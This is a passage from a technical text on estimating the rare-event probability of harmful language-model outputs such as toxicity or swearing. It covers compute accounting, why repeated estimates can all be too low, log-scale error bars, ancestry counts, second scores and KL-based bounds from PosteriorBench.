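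Calls to the judge, meaning the classifier or model that supplies the score, can dominate $C$. For example, if the program scores a 200-token completion every 20 tokens, the judge reads 20 tokens, then 40, and so on up to 200, for a total of 1,100 tokens per particle. If reading a token takes as much compute as generating one, each particle takes 1,300 units of compute, while a direct completion, scored only at the end, takes 400. This 3.25-fold increase outweighs the savings of a method that needs half as many completions, but not those of a method that needs a thousandth as many.

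Caching can reduce this computation. If the judge processes text from left to right and keeps its cache between checkpoints, it only has to process the new tokens and any question that comes after the text. The generating model's own cache also takes up memory. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, this is about 131 kilobytes per token, or about 26 gigabytes for 1,000 texts of 200 tokens that share no opening text.

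In Markov chain moves, the program uses compute on rejected proposals as well as accepted ones. If it accepts 9% of its suffix rewrites, it generates and judges about 11 endings for every one it keeps. Moves that need the text's probability also require scoring tokens, which takes less time than generating them but about the same amount of arithmetic.

Xun and colleagues count generating a response, computing its probability and taking a training step on it as one inference each, and find this accurate to within a factor of two. The count omits calls to the separate language model that writes candidate system prompts, so it understates the compute required by methods that use such a model.

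$C$ should also include training and tuning. If training takes $K$ units of compute and the user makes $M$ estimates with the result, each estimate should include a share $K/M$. If a user tries 20 scores and reports the best one, all 20 sets of runs count towards that estimate, unless the same score is then used for many other prompts. Tuning on the test event is worse, because the chosen setting may have done well by chance. Xun and colleagues avoid this by tuning on two combinations of prompt and behaviour outside their 21 tasks, but the compute they report covers only the final runs.

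### Why a stable estimate can be far too low

Repeated runs can give similar estimates that are all far too low, because the variation between them reflects only the outcomes they produced. In the earlier example of stories with an unusual opening, about 6% of runs find the second route, so it takes 49 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

The same thing happens with importance sampling, and PosteriorBench measured it. Xun and colleagues cite a result that an accurate estimate needs about

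$$\frac{e^{\mathrm{KL}}}{q}$$

draws, where KL is the divergence averaged over real hits and $q$ is the sampler's hit rate. With fewer draws, the estimate is likely to be too low. A divergence of 8 and a hit rate of 25%, for instance, require about 12,000 draws. By this rule, 1,394 of the 4,968 samplers that passed the threshold needed fewer than the 960 draws they had, and their median error was only about 7%. The others mostly underestimated $p$, and by more when they needed more draws.

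A high hit rate does not protect against this. A sampler that writes the same swearing response every time has a hit rate of 100% but misses almost all other swearing responses.

### Checks that help

Independent repeats are the first check, and they waste little computation because the final estimate can be their average. In the example with the unusual opening, ten runs of 1,000 particles find the second route about as often as one run of 10,000, and they also show how much the estimates vary. Taking the median or removing outliers would discard the runs that found the second route.

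Error bars should be calculated on a logarithmic scale. Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on a two-input problem and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, while their logarithms were close to normal. With a relative standard deviation of 60%, the usual 95% interval for one run would extend from below zero to 2.2 times the estimate, while an interval calculated on a logarithmic scale would extend by a factor of about three in each direction. Neither interval accounts for a route to the rare event that every run missed.

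Counting the distinct ancestors of the final hits shows how much of their apparent variety is real. The program records which original particle each hit descends from. If 900 hits descend from two particles, they contain at most two independent openings, however different their endings are. Recording each ancestor's share of the estimate also helps, since ten ancestors are not much better than one if one accounts for 95% of the total. For suffix resampling, the equivalent is to count the distinct prefixes of 20, 50 or 100 tokens that remain among the hits.

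A low count is a warning but does not prove that the estimate is wrong, since ancestry made no difference in the all-"b" example. The estimate can also be wrong when the count is high, because the count cannot include descendants of an opening that was never sampled.

Running the method again with a second score can reveal routes that the first score handles badly. Both versions estimate the same $p$, so a clear disagreement means that at least one needs more particles or misses part of the event. In the two-route simulation by Bréhier and colleagues, the second score revealed the route that the first usually missed. For toxicity, the second score could be another classifier's rating of the prefix, while the original classifier still determines which finished stories count. But two classifiers trained on similar data may both give low ratings to the same veiled threats, so agreement between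 the two estimates is weaker evidence that no route was missed.

Testing a score on known hits takes less computation. These hits can come from user reports or from people who try to provoke the behaviour. The program scores each hit at every checkpoint and checks whether the levels would have discarded it. For instance, any level above $-4.13$ at token 8 would have removed the donkey story in the Weighted Ensemble study. Known hits can show that a route to the behaviour exists, but not how much that route contributes to $p$.

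The best check on the early levels is probably to compare the splitting run with direct sampling at an easier threshold. At a threshold with probability $10^{-3}$, 100,000 direct completions give about 100 hits and a relative error of 10%. A splitting run has to pass this threshold anyway, so the tester can compare its estimate there with the direct one. The tester can also compare the two sets of hits, for example by the share that contain a threat or begin with dialogue.

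The 100 direct hits can seed subset simulation, which then has only three levels left to reach $10^{-6}$. Each seed has an independent opening, so the run avoids the loss of variety in the first three levels. The 100,000 completions are about 18 times as many evaluations as the idealised six-level run uses, but a thousandth of what direct sampling would need for a 10% error at $10^{-6}$. The run could still miss a route that contributes almost nothing at $10^{-3}$ but dominates at $10^{-6}$.

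When exact hits are available, they can also limit how low the true probability could be overestimated or underestimated. Let $Q$ be a trained sampler with hit rate $q$, and average $\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ first over the sampler's own hits and then over real ones. Adding $\ln q$ to each average gives

$$\ln q + \mathbb{E}_{\text{sampler's hits}}\left[\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right] \;\le\; \ln p \;\le\; \ln q + \mathbb{E}_{\text{real hits}}\left[\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

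The gaps on the two sides are the two KL divergences from PosteriorBench. Xun and colleagues use an estimate of the left side to choose between samplers. Zhao and colleagues derive an upper bound for sequential Monte Carlo, which also needs an exact sample of the target. For swearing in response to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged", the fine-tuned model's divergences imply that $p$ is between about $8 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$. The reference value is $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The range is wide, but it is narrow enough to show that an estimate of $10^{-8}$ is far too low. Each real hit takes $1/p$ direct completions on average, so this check is feasible at $10^{-5}$ but impractical at $10^{-9}$.
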